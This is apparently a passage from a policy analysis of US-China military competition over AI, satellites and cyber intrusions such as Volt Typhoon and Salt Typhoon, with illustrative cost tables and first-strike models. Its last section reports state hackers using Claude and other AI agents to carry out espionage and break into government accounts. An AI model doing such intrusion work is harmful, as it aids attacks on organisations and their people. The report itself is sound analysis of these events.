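Speed is also a reason to let software defend a network, and the rivalry adds to the pressure to do so. After American officials found Chinese hackers already in place in the networks of pipelines and other infrastructure, they could hardly assume that a war would begin with a warning.

Banks and hospitals also face fast attacks from criminals, and security companies sell them much the same automated defences as they sell to militaries. A military would buy these products even if criminals were its only attackers. To show that the rivalry hastened the purchase, one would need evidence that officials brought a deadline forward after an intrusion. The Volt Typhoon intrusions gave officials a motive to do so, but so far there is no evidence that they did. AI that finds software flaws may strengthen that motive by giving defenders less time to repair those flaws.

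The Chinese evidence is also ambiguous. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province published a notice for a cyber range, a closed network on which staff practise attack and defence. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites the notice as a sign of how the PLA might use advanced chips. But any large military needs somewhere to train its network staff, and the notice appeared too soon after Trump ordered Golden Dome to be a likely response.

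### What the PLA asks companies for

The PLA's purchasing requests provide more evidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids, especially from companies it had not worked with before. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) translated the requests with a language model and then read many of them closely.

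In several requests, PLA units asked for software to work out a satellite's orbit and which way it is facing, detect unexpected changes in its orbit, and let satellites in low orbit watch others higher up. They also made many requests for ways to find submarines, including software that recognises a vessel from its sound. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). Probasco and colleagues find a particular emphasis on countering American advantages at sea and in space.

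These PLA procurement notices are the best public evidence that the rivalry shapes Chinese military AI. A country with no powerful opponent in orbit would have less use for software that analyzes the orientation of foreign satellites. The PLA wrote the notices to get bids, so they are less likely than speeches to be for show.

The notices about space, however, are shorter and vaguer than the others. The "algorithm" in some may be ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor picks up. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, so the share for space is unknown. The notices are also only requests, so they do not show that anyone delivered a working system.

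Many of the PLA's requests had nothing to do with American satellites, such as those for fog and tide forecasts, translation from Ukrainian, and portable equipment for making deepfakes in Tibet. The PLA also values software that helps commanders make decisions, partly because it considers its own officers weak, which would be a problem against any enemy.

Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experiments and prototypes. A small software prototype takes a few months in most places, so the short deadlines don't necessarily show haste. All the requests predate Golden Dome, so they cannot be a response to it. They may be a response to older American strengths, which would make them evidence of a long rivalry rather than a sudden acceleration.

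### The case against an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disputed the idea of an AI arms race in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that two countries adopting such a technology are not in an arms race, even if their militaries use it. He adds that military spending on AI is not growing as rapidly as spending does in an arms race.

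Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, but they accept that this competition could include an arms race in military uses. Hatz lists Scharre among those who accept this.

Commercial competition could also explain the pace. In October 2026, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion, much of it on the data centres and chips that AI needs.

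Total spending on military AI is hard to calculate because the money is scattered through the budgets for ships, satellites and command systems, but Golden Dome gives a sense of scale. *CBO Tells Merkley*, from Senator Merkley's office, puts Congress's 2025 allocation for air and missile defence at $25 billion, and the Pentagon wants $17 billion more for Golden Dome. Most of that $42 billion will surely go on hardware, but even if all of it went to AI, it would be less than 6 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in one year.

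Militaries are mostly customers for technology that others pay to develop. The January 2026 memorandum ties the Pentagon's schedule to the companies' by requiring new models within 30 days of their public release. One of the Chinese notices that ETO cites is for a system that would use DeepSeek, a commercial Chinese model, to command unmanned vehicles. When better models appear, both militaries speed up at the same time, and each can easily mistake the other's acceleration for a reaction to its own actions.

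The pattern extends beyond the two rivals. Probasco and colleagues mention Israel's Lavender and Gospel and Ukraine's Delta alongside America's Maven, all systems that help commanders make sense of large amounts of data. Israel and Ukraine did not build theirs out of concern for the balance of power in orbit. This looks like parallel modernisation, in which many armed forces adopt the same useful tools at about the same time.

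Smaller wars may speed up military AI competition more than rivalry in space does. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that such wars are likely to accelerate it because they show what works and spread it to other countries. The PLA Daily commentary that urged faster adoption after the Iran war fits this account. Its author was reacting to American use of AI in Iran, even though the United States had not interfered with any Chinese satellites.

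The two countries also compete over AI itself. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted Washington to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. They expect such a race to speed up military AI too. If they are right, the rivalry matters a great deal, but pledges about satellites and networks would barely slow the race.

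The figures on growth are the weakest part of the sceptics' case. Scharre made the argument about spending five years ago, and a comparison with Amazon does not test it, because a small budget can grow very fast. Chinese contract counts don't settle the matter either. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the PLA in 2023 and 2024, shared among 1,560 organisations, while an earlier CSET study examined 343 contracts from 2020. The eightfold difference does not measure growth, because the earlier study covered only equipment, included purchases by state-owned arms companies and looked at a single year.

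### Faster deployment without an arms race

The sceptics are probably right that there is no arms race in AI as a whole, but each military could still influence how soon the other fields its systems. In a security dilemma, a government may field a system it already owns because it fears what its rival is about to do. It can shorten the tests or stop requiring a person to approve each decision, and neither requires much spending. Guetlein's plan to add automation as a threat grows would take effect without a new contract, so it would not show up in a study of budgets. Scharre also warns that belief in an arms race could lead countries to cut corners on testing.

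Extra attention to safety may not prevent this. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with a race for patents. In that model, spending more on safety can increase the danger, because competitors who feel safer deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

Each country can also cite the other's haste as a reason to speed up. Probasco and colleagues conclude that China's short deadlines should encourage American leaders to reform how they buy weapons and to experiment faster. They also want AI adopted responsibly, and they recommend talks with China on systems that help commanders decide. But a Chinese officer could read the call for reform and faster experimentation as proof that the Americans are speeding up. Both sides would be responding sensibly to the evidence they had, and they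 could do so without larger budgets.

Golden Dome could start a more mechanical version of this. Lamb points out that an opponent could defeat the interceptors with missiles that burn for a shorter time. If engineers cut the boost needed to reach Seattle from 150 seconds to 130, the defenders would have to cut assessment from 30 seconds to ten to keep 75 seconds for the interceptor's flight. They could instead buy many more interceptors, but faster software would be cheaper. No evidence yet shows that China is shortening its missiles' burn time for this reason. If it did, an American defence would have led to a Chinese countermeasure that made the Americans rely more on automation, and each side would see its own step as protection.

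The rivalry in space best explains Chinese software for studying foreign satellites and the tools both militaries use to watch for suspicious manoeuvres. It explains little about Golden Dome's need for speed, which comes from nuclear missiles. Image sorting and automated network defence would exist anyway. Fear of losing satellites and networks early in a war probably makes both militaries want them sooner, but any estimate of how much sooner would be a guess. Evidence that a PLA unit had halved its deadlines after an American deployment in orbit, or that an American office had done so after a Chinese one, would be much stronger than anything either government has published.

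## Who gains by striking first in space

Fear of losing satellites on the first day of a war makes sense only if an attacker does better by striking early than by waiting. American commanders often take this for granted. In 2020 General Jay Raymond, who then led the Space Force, spoke of reducing "the first mover advantage" in orbit. In *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas of the RAND Corporation criticize officials for using such phrases without saying what they are comparing. They argue that the right comparison is between striking first and waiting. A country that strikes first could finish a space battle with more satellites than its enemy and still be worse off than if it had waited.

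### First-strike stability

A crisis has *first-strike stability* when neither side expects to do better by attacking first. Nuclear strategists developed the idea, and Forrest Morgan (2010) applied it to satellites in a RAND study, *Deterrence and first-strike stability in space*.

If one country relies on a few satellites that its enemy can destroy, both have a reason to attack early. Schneider makes a similar argument about digital networks. Each side's temptation to strike first increases the other's, even if neither government wants a war.

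Nuclear rivals have a strong reason to hold back because each fears losing its cities. According to Eric Sayers's review of Morgan's study in Strategic Studies Quarterly, this fear is largely absent in space. Morgan therefore wants to deter attacks by threatening to punish them and by making satellites harder to disable, so that an attacker would gain less. Sharing satellites with allies would help, because an attacker would then risk a conflict with several countries. Morgan also thinks that trying to dominate space would be a losing policy for a country as dependent on satellites as the United States.

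In 2010 Morgan warned that stability might be eroding, as more countries learned to interfere with the satellites that American forces used. Sayers thought the study paid too little attention to one remedy, spreading the work among many small satellites. SpaceX has since done this with Starlink.

### The cost of attacking a satellite

China does not publish the price of its anti-satellite missiles, so the prices below are invented. The figure of 11,000 satellites is roughly the size of Starlink, and the four large satellites represent a small group used for reconnaissance or missile warning. In this example, every missile hits its target.

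| | 11,000 small satellites | Four large satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one missile | $10 million | $10 million |
| Price of one replacement satellite, with launch | $1 million | $2 billion |
| Missiles needed to destroy half | 5,500 | 2 |
| Cost to the attacker | $55 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of replacing the losses | $5.5 billion | $4 billion |

The attacker spends $10 for every $1 of damage to the small satellites, but only half a cent for every $1 of damage to the large ones. Attacking the large satellites would cost less than the damage it caused even if the assumed prices were badly wrong, because a missile would have to cost 200 times as much before the two sides' costs were equal. For the small satellites, a tenfold drop in the missile's price, to $1 million, would make the costs equal, though the attacker would still need 5,500 missiles.

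The gain from striking first also depends on what the attacker would lose by waiting. A defender who expects an attack can move satellites, switch to others or bomb the launchers. Suppose a missile has a 90 percent chance of success in a surprise attack and a 50 percent chance against an alert defender. If the attacker has *M* missiles and the defender has *N* satellites, striking first destroys an extra *M* × (0.9 − 0.5) / *N* of the fleet. That is 40 percent with four missiles and four large satellites, but less than 0.2 percent with 50 missiles and 11,000 small satellites.

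Starlink's users would hardly notice such a loss. Satellites in low orbit move so fast that any gap over Taiwan would pass within minutes. The large satellites are a more serious worry, but Bleddyn Bowen of Durham University told Cook that Western networks have back-ups for damaged systems, so losing a few might do less damage than it appears from the table.

Even a large constellation can be vulnerable to a first strike. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome implies about $720 billion for 7,800 orbiting interceptors, or $92 million for each place in the constellation over 20 years. If each place needs four satellites in that time, each satellite costs up to $23 million, more than twice the assumed price of a missile. The constellation would be just large enough to engage ten missiles launched almost together, so only a small number of interceptors could be within range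 at any moment. An attacker might destroy only those and then fire its nuclear missiles through the gap before others arrived.

China also has much to lose. It put a record 384 satellites into orbit in 2025, according to *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026), an article from the Indian news agency ANI. At that rate it would need about four years to replace the 1,506 payloads it had in June 2026. McClintock and colleagues expect China's growing dependence on satellites to make it less likely to attack first in space, except in times of high political tension, which would include a crisis over Taiwan.

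### Debris and jamming

Shattering a satellite endangers the attacker's own spacecraft. According to European Space Agency figures that Cook cites, a fragment larger than one centimetre would probably disable a spacecraft, and one larger than ten centimetres would destroy it. Destroying thousands of Starlink satellites would endanger China's astronauts and scatter so many fragments that China itself might struggle to use low orbit.

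Jamming involves no such risk. It can also defeat a constellation of any size, because it can drown out the signal where the user receives it. The Secure World Foundation reports that in January 2026 Iran briefly cut its population off from the internet by sending false signals to Starlink terminals, even though Starlink had thousands of satellites in orbit.

A country that jams satellite signals first risks less than one that fires missiles, because the country being jammed expects to get its satellite service back and is under less pressure to retaliate at once. But a jammer on the ground covers a limited area, and the advantage may not last because the enemy can trace the jammer's transmissions and bomb it.

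Jamming is harder to deter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Will Have a Tough Time Deterring All Chinese Attacks in Space* describes a study concluding that the United States may be able to deter Chinese attacks that create debris or kill people, but that deterring every attack on American satellites could be "extremely challenging". If that is right, a war in space would probably begin with jamming. The victim might then think a worse attack was coming and fire its missiles.

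A nuclear explosion in orbit would overturn the cost comparison, because a single weapon could disable thousands of satellites. The US Defense Intelligence Agency believes that Russia is developing a satellite to carry one, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). Such a weapon would damage Chinese and Russian satellites as well as American ones, but Russia depends on space less than China or the United States does. In November 2026 German media reported that Russia was preparing to launch the satellite. German authorities took the reports seriously but did not confirm them, and Russia did not comment.

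### The American disclosure and the Chinese test

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the Space Force has "on-orbit space control weapons". This was the Pentagon's most direct admission so far that it operates offensive systems in space, according to Albon (2026) in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*. Meink said the weapons could defend American forces against hostile action. Asked for details, he said only that the phrase was "very well thought out", according to Smith (2026) in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*.

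Meink would not say whether the weapons were *kinetic*, meaning they physically strike a target, or worked by other means such as jamming. In October, Victoria Samson and Almudena Azcárate Ortega argued in the Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* that the weapons were probably jammers or spoofers, because American policy is to avoid creating debris. But Cook quotes a military spokesperson as saying they include both "kinetic and non-kinetic" weapons. The number of weapons and their launch dates remain secret.

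A government that reveals a weapon hopes to deter its rivals, but it also gives them time to copy the weapon or find a defence. Samson worries that the American announcement will backfire. The United States depends on space more than any other country, and China and Russia could now cite American weapons to justify their own.

About six weeks later, China tested a weapon in low Earth orbit. Reuters published the first public account on 1 December, citing four anonymous people (*China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). They said the test took place in late October, a few hundred kilometres up. Only one described the weapon, as part of a kinetic system that could hit another satellite with a missile or projectile. Two said China had launched it several months earlier, and two said the test left no dangerous debris. A Pentagon official confirmed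 that China had tested a space weapon but gave no details. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the test and declined to say whether China had weapons in space.

Nobody has said publicly which spacecraft China used, whether it fired anything or how many such weapons China has. Trevithick and Altman (2026) point out in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* that a country can fire a projectile in orbit without hitting anything, as the United States accused Russia of doing in 2020.

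The link between the two events is unclear as well. China probably launched its weapon before Meink spoke, and must have begun work on it much earlier, so the American announcement cannot have caused the programme, though it might have influenced the date of the test. American officials may also have noticed the Chinese launch and revealed their own weapons in response. Asked about the Chinese test, President Trump replied that the United States was testing weapons in space too.

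Weapons in orbit could be worse for stability than missiles on the ground. A mobile missile launcher can be hidden, so a country that attacks first may still fail to protect its satellites from it. An orbiting weapon follows a path that the enemy can track, and it is as fragile as the satellites it threatens. A commander who expects to lose it early in a war has a reason to use it early. Gallagher and Sankaran (2023) argue in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* that the greatest danger from new space technology comes from how countries react to what they think others might do. Secrecy about these weapons leaves countries to guess what others can do with them.

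### The Defense Intelligence Agency's October assessment

The DIA released the third edition of its assessment, *Challenges to Security in Space*, on 26 October 2026, at about the time of the Chinese test. The earlier editions came out in 2019 and 2022. The agency is more confident about some weapons than others.

The agency states as fact that China has ground-based missiles able to destroy satellites. It judges that China "probably intends" to deploy more of them, with enough range to reach low, medium and high orbits, which would put missile-warning satellites at risk. The agency only suspects that China's 27 experimental TJS satellites could harm other spacecraft. It also reports Chinese research on weapons that would strike the Earth's surface from orbit.

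U.S. intelligence forecasts that China could have directed-energy weapons in orbit by the end of the decade, Altman (2026) reports in *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites*. These weapons would use lasers or microwaves, and they could seriously threaten large constellations because they can fire repeatedly. If one weapon cost $500 million and disabled 1,000 small satellites, the attacker would spend $500,000 per satellite, half the assumed price of a replacement. But the weapon would have to come within range of all 1,000 before the defender destroyed it, and there is no public evidence that China has built one.

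### Close approaches

In September 2025, the United States and Britain carried out their first joint operation in space, about 83 kilometres above a Chinese satellite, Shiyan 12-01. American operators in Colorado directed the operation. The two governments announced it but did not mention the Chinese satellite. Reuters learned from Slingshot Aerospace, a space intelligence company, that the satellite was nearby, according to The Straits Times. Reuters calls it a suspected spy satellite, but China's state news agency, Xinhua, has said it surveys the space environment.

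The United States and China both fly satellites close to those of other countries. American surveillance satellites have flown close to the Chinese satellites TJS-15, TJS-16 and TJS-17, the Secure World Foundation reports. TJS satellites have also passed within 10 kilometres of foreign spacecraft, according to the DIA. In the second half of 2025, two other Chinese satellites, SJ-21 and SJ-25, docked and separated, and one probably refuelled the other. Refuelling would prolong a satellite's useful life, but it would also let a hostile satellite chase its target for longer.

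Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, who was involved in the US–British operation, told Reuters that flying close to a satellite can show whether an ally's is working or an adversary's is "doing something it shouldn't". Flying close is also a good way to prepare an attack. A satellite 10 kilometres from its target and closing at 10 metres a second would arrive in about 17 minutes. McClintock and colleagues cite the analyst Brian Chow's warning that China could place several such "space stalkers" near critical American satellites and attack them almost simultaneously, before anyone could save them. Surprise would help the attacker far more in that case than in an attack on Starlink.

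Governments may misread a spacecraft's harmless approach because few people can see what happened. Brigadier General Brian Sidari, a Space Force intelligence official, told a conference that unintended escalation was among his biggest concerns (The Washington Times, 2025). Unlike in air operations, he said, "in space not everybody can see it."

### What AI adds to attack and defence

A satellite pursuing another must estimate its target's orbit, predict where it will go and fire its engine to meet it. If the target changes orbit, the pursuer has to calculate again, and each correction uses fuel. AI could choose the next manoeuvre on board instead of waiting for instructions from the ground. Chinese researchers with military links are working on satellites that pursue and capture others, and on ways to make their fuel last, according to patent-related documents, procurement notices and academic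 papers that Reuters reviewed. China's SJ-21 has towed a satellite, but that satellite was dead and could not manoeuvre away. The work on pursuit is still research, and there is no public evidence that either country has an AI-guided pursuit satellite in service.

AI could also help an attacker decide which satellites to hit. The PLA has requested software for studying satellites, and could use it to choose targets as well as for surveillance. The AI that China has fielded tracks targets on Earth from orbit rather than choosing satellites to attack.

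On the defending side, commercial companies already use software to track satellites well enough to reveal manoeuvres that governments don't disclose. Much of this work needs only ordinary orbital calculations. AI would be most useful for warning of suspicious manoeuvres. The PLA has asked for software to detect them, but nobody outside China knows whether it received any that works.

If a constellation loses a satellite, software can reroute messages through the others. Fixed rules can handle this, but AI would be more useful if it could predict which links an enemy was about to jam. There is no public evidence that either military relies on AI for rerouting.

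These uses would affect the incentive to strike first differently. In the example of four missiles and four large satellites, surprise raised each missile's chance of success from 50 to 90 percent. If better warning cut the chance in a surprise attack to 60 percent, striking first would destroy only an extra 10 percent of the fleet, instead of 40 percent. Better pursuit could reduce the attacker's incentive by the same amount if it raised the chance of success against an alert defender to 80 percent, because surprise would again add only 10 percentage points. But the defender would then expect to lose at least three of its four satellites with or without surprise, and would have more reason to destroy the attacker's weapons first. Warning software reduces the attacker's incentive to strike first without increasing the defender's, provided that it does not mistake an ordinary approach for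 an attack.

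## Who gains by striking first in cyberspace

Unlike a missile strike on a satellite, a serious cyberattack usually depends on months of work inside the target network, so when a crisis begins, each country may already have hackers in the other's systems. Their commanders have to decide whether to use that access at once or save it, while officials who discover the hackers have to decide whether to shut them out quietly or retaliate.

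### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed hacking group that has been breaking into American organisations since mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) lists victims in communications, shipping, transport, utilities and government. Some are on the US mainland and others on Guam, the Pacific island whose American bases would support a defence of Taiwan.

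Officials have become surer of the purpose of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. In May 2023, Microsoft had only "medium confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. On 7 February 2024, more than a dozen American agencies issued a warning with agencies from four allied countries (Rosenzweig 2024, *Volt Typhoon and the Disruption of the U.S. Cyber Strategy*). By then, officials were saying that the group was preparing to disrupt or destroy essential services in a crisis or war (Lonergan and Poznansky 2025, *A Tale of Two Typhoons*).

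American authorities disrupted one of Volt Typhoon's hidden networks in early 2024, but the hackers already had another and came to rely on it more. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen have notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, universities, and water, energy, rail and aviation organisations. The researchers do not think they have found all the victims. According to unnamed sources in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the victims also include Energy Department facilities.

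Several governments and at least two companies have reported Chinese hackers in these networks, which is strong evidence that they are there. Their purpose is inferred from their targets, and some of these, such as universities and defence contractors, are ones that spies ordinarily choose. China is therefore probably not ready to sabotage all of the hundreds of victims. Nobody has published a case in which the group used its access to cause damage.

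Beijing officially denies involvement, but The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. If they were right, China wants Washington to know about at least some of its access.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is an espionage campaign against telephone companies. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), the hackers got into hundreds of companies, including AT&T, Verizon and the satellite operator Viasat, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior American officials. Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* adds that they copied conversations and gained the ability to track the movements of intelligence officers.

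The hackers may have had access for as long as three years. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* reports that in 2026, two years after the discovery, Washington still could not confidently say they were gone. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government learned four years ago of security weaknesses that had left the country's telephone networks in a "perilous" state.

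The official view that this was spying is well supported, since the hackers took what spies usually want. A speaker on the national-security website Lawfare said that China's Ministry of State Security typically does such work, while the PLA prepares attacks on infrastructure.

Evidence against particular Chinese companies is weaker. A congressional investigation found that three state-owned Chinese telecommunications firms had kept equipment and connections in the United States, and that one firm's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). In the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts replied that the accusation misunderstood how global communications work (Chen (2026), in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). They have a point,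 because hackers can send traffic across a company's network without its help.

### Chinese accusations against American agencies

China has claimed that Volt Typhoon is a CIA asset. TechRadar's *American cyber brass calls for retaliatory strikes against China* finds fairly reliable evidence that the group works for the Chinese state, and findings by Microsoft and Lumen support that.

Other Chinese accusations are more plausible. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of a hacking campaign from 2022 to 2024 against the centre that keeps China's official time. Banks, power grids and satellite navigation all need precise time, so access to the centre could help with sabotage as well as spying. Six months earlier, police in Harbin had accused three people they said worked for the NSA of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games. Chinese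 agencies gathered the evidence in both cases, and no American agency has confirmed it.

The general charge that the United States hacks China is well founded. Leaked NSA documents describe such operations, and declassified documents show that preparing foreign networks for attack was one of U.S. Cyber Command's core tasks from the start. In May 2026, President Trump said he had told Xi Jinping, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. The remark does not reveal which Chinese networks American hackers have entered or whether they could disable them.

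### Why hackers might use their access early

Access to a network lasts only until the defender notices the intruder, repairs the flaw or replaces the equipment. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that this favours great powers and may explain why countries use cyberweapons less than they hack for espionage. A spy can keep using the same access, but an attack reveals it and probably ends it.

In a crisis, access to an adversary's networks becomes more valuable and easier to lose. As Buchanan and Cunningham point out in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), defenders search harder when they expect an attack, and by then it is almost certainly too late for the intruder to prepare a replacement. The intruder's commander may therefore want to attack before losing access.

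A rough calculation shows how strong the temptation to attack early is. Let *w* be the chance that war will break out anyway, and *q* the chance of losing the access before it does. Let *G* be the military gain from using the access in a war, and *L* the loss from starting a war that would not otherwise have happened. Attacking early has an expected gain of *w* × *q* × *G* and an expected loss of (1 − *w*) × *L*. The values of *G* and *L* below are invented.

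| Gain, *G* | Loss, *L* | Chance of losing access, *q* | An early attack pays if the chance of war is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 67% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |

Even a commander who is certain to lose access to an enemy network should wait to attack unless war is very likely or the attack would do enormous damage. The decision depends more on how much damage the attack would do than on the risk that the enemy will discover the access.

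Both China and Russia have waited rather than strike first. China's Volt Typhoon hackers responded to exposure by rebuilding. Lonergan and Poznansky note that Washington accused Russia in 2018 of getting into American energy, water and aviation networks, but that Russia does not appear to have used this access against the United States, even after invading Ukraine in 2022. But neither country expected an immediate war with the United States, so their restraint does not show what China would do in a crisis over Taiwan.

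### When defenders find an intruder

Network defenders can often shut out an intruder without attacking anyone, but satellite operators cannot do this to a hostile spacecraft. In 2024, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues expelled Salt Typhoon's hackers by cutting the cable of a compromised machine. T-Mobile's staff had been searching for months by then, which is longer than leaders would have in a crisis.

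Buchanan and Cunningham give several reasons those leaders might use force instead. They might fear losing military systems they need, or see the intrusion as a sign that a wider attack is about to begin. They might also act in anger, or not know that their own specialists consider such intrusions routine. In 1998, during tensions with Iraq, a break-in at military logistics and communications networks alarmed American officials, who prepared to respond before learning that the intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

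Countries seldom answer cyberattacks with force. In surveys, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Buchanan and Cunningham still conclude that the danger of escalation cannot be dismissed, partly because they found no evidence that China had carefully assessed it.

### What an attack could achieve

The Pentagon has judged that Chinese cyberattacks could cause "localized, temporary disruptions" to American infrastructure, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defense Department Report Highlights Cyber Threat from China*. Most past attacks on infrastructure have had similarly limited effects. Hackers cut the power to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians in 2015 and 2016, but only for hours. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, published by the British think tank RUSI in August 2025, found that there had been no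 "catastrophic nationwide cyber attack".

Iran's cyberattacks in 2026 were more serious than most. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren and Segal, 2026) describes attacks in July on water utilities in at least 12 American states, which reportedly caused a loss of pressure in some places. In August, The Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. Low water pressure is dangerous for a hospital or a fire brigade, but it would not stop a fleet from leaving port.

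A short disruption is more useful if an attacker has other forces ready to exploit it. Ferren's earlier article, *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, cites the American operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Cyber Command reportedly helped clear a path for special forces, and Trump said the operation had blacked out much of Caracas. The PLA also plans to combine cyberattacks with physical ones from the start of a war. If China hoped to seize Taiwan before American forces arrived, delaying them by even a few days could be valuable.

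A cyber first strike is most attractive to a government that has already decided on war. Lonergan and Poznansky think little could deter China from attacking the networks that move American troops once it had made that decision. Attacking civilian water and power would be a worse choice, because it might unite the American public behind the war. China may still use disruptive attacks as a warning in a crisis, and Segal, in *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, thinks this could provoke a physical response.

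### The Cyber Gap

*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the United States can neither keep Chinese hackers out nor deter them. The report blames insecure products, old equipment and unsteady government policy. As a result, China can threaten systems that Americans need "to fight, govern, and function", and nothing Washington has done has changed China's behaviour.

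Ferren and colleagues want Washington to make big technology companies share what they know about Chinese intrusions. They also want the government to hold vendors liable for insecure products, set compulsory standards for essential services, rebuild weakened federal agencies, and prepare sanctions and export controls. They want Cyber Command to disrupt Chinese hacking operations. They accept that China would still find ways in, but they expect each intrusion to take more resources and do less harm.

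The main objection, which Ferren himself made earlier in 2026, is that the United States would struggle to deter China by disrupting or punishing its hacking. American hackers find it hard to get into China's well-guarded networks, and if they disable one Chinese contractor, others take over. Beijing also considers its hacking essential to national security, so mild punishments will not stop it, and American leaders have been unwilling to order severe ones. Volt Typhoon's recovery after 2024 supports this objection. *The Cyber Gap* partly allows for it by treating disruption as a way to gain time to build better defences.

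*Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) is more hopeful about punishment. It argues that the threat of force has largely deterred governments from the gravest cyberattacks and has failed only against lesser ones. Vish therefore proposes that Washington forbid China to enter systems that have no value for espionage, whatever the hackers intend, and answer every violation with measures such as trade restrictions. This rule would avoid arguments about intent, but the United States would have to follow it too, and it is poorly placed to demand such restraint while its president says that "we do plenty" of hacking.

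Better defences and more offensive operations also have different effects in a crisis. A utility that can restore its service quickly gives China less reason to attack and does not threaten anyone. More American hackers in Chinese networks would give Beijing more intrusions that it could misread. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Snyder and Healey (2026) doubt that constant offensive operations will bring stability.

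### When more investment favours the defender

Better AI lets both attackers and defenders search software for flaws much more thoroughly. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that if both sides keep investing more, the attacker may gain at first and the defender later. They also apply this to invasions. When both armies are small, the defender cannot cover a long border, so the attacker can slip through a gap. If both armies grow enough, the defender can guard the whole border.

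Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
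| 99% | 1 |

Searching for more flaws helps the attacker at first, because the defender still misses most of the flaws the attacker finds. Once the defender has already found more than half of those flaws, further searching no longer helps the attacker.

The defender's advantage may come very late, though, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Even when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, there is a 63 percent chance that the attacker has found at least one that the defender missed. The defender also has to repair the flaws it finds. If it repairs only half, the number the attacker can use keeps rising as both sides find more, from about 10 to almost 50, and the defender never gains the advantage.

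### AI in attacks

In November 2025, the American AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at speeds no human team could match, and people stepped in for only a few important decisions in each operation. Claude's results sometimes included information that was made up or already public, so people had to check them.

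A later operation in Taiwan did more damage. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how hackers used up to eight AI agents against the Taiwanese government over four days in July 2026. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but reported no disruption. The Israeli security company Dream, which studied the operation, could not identify the hackers' AI model. Investigators suspect a link to China but have not proved one.

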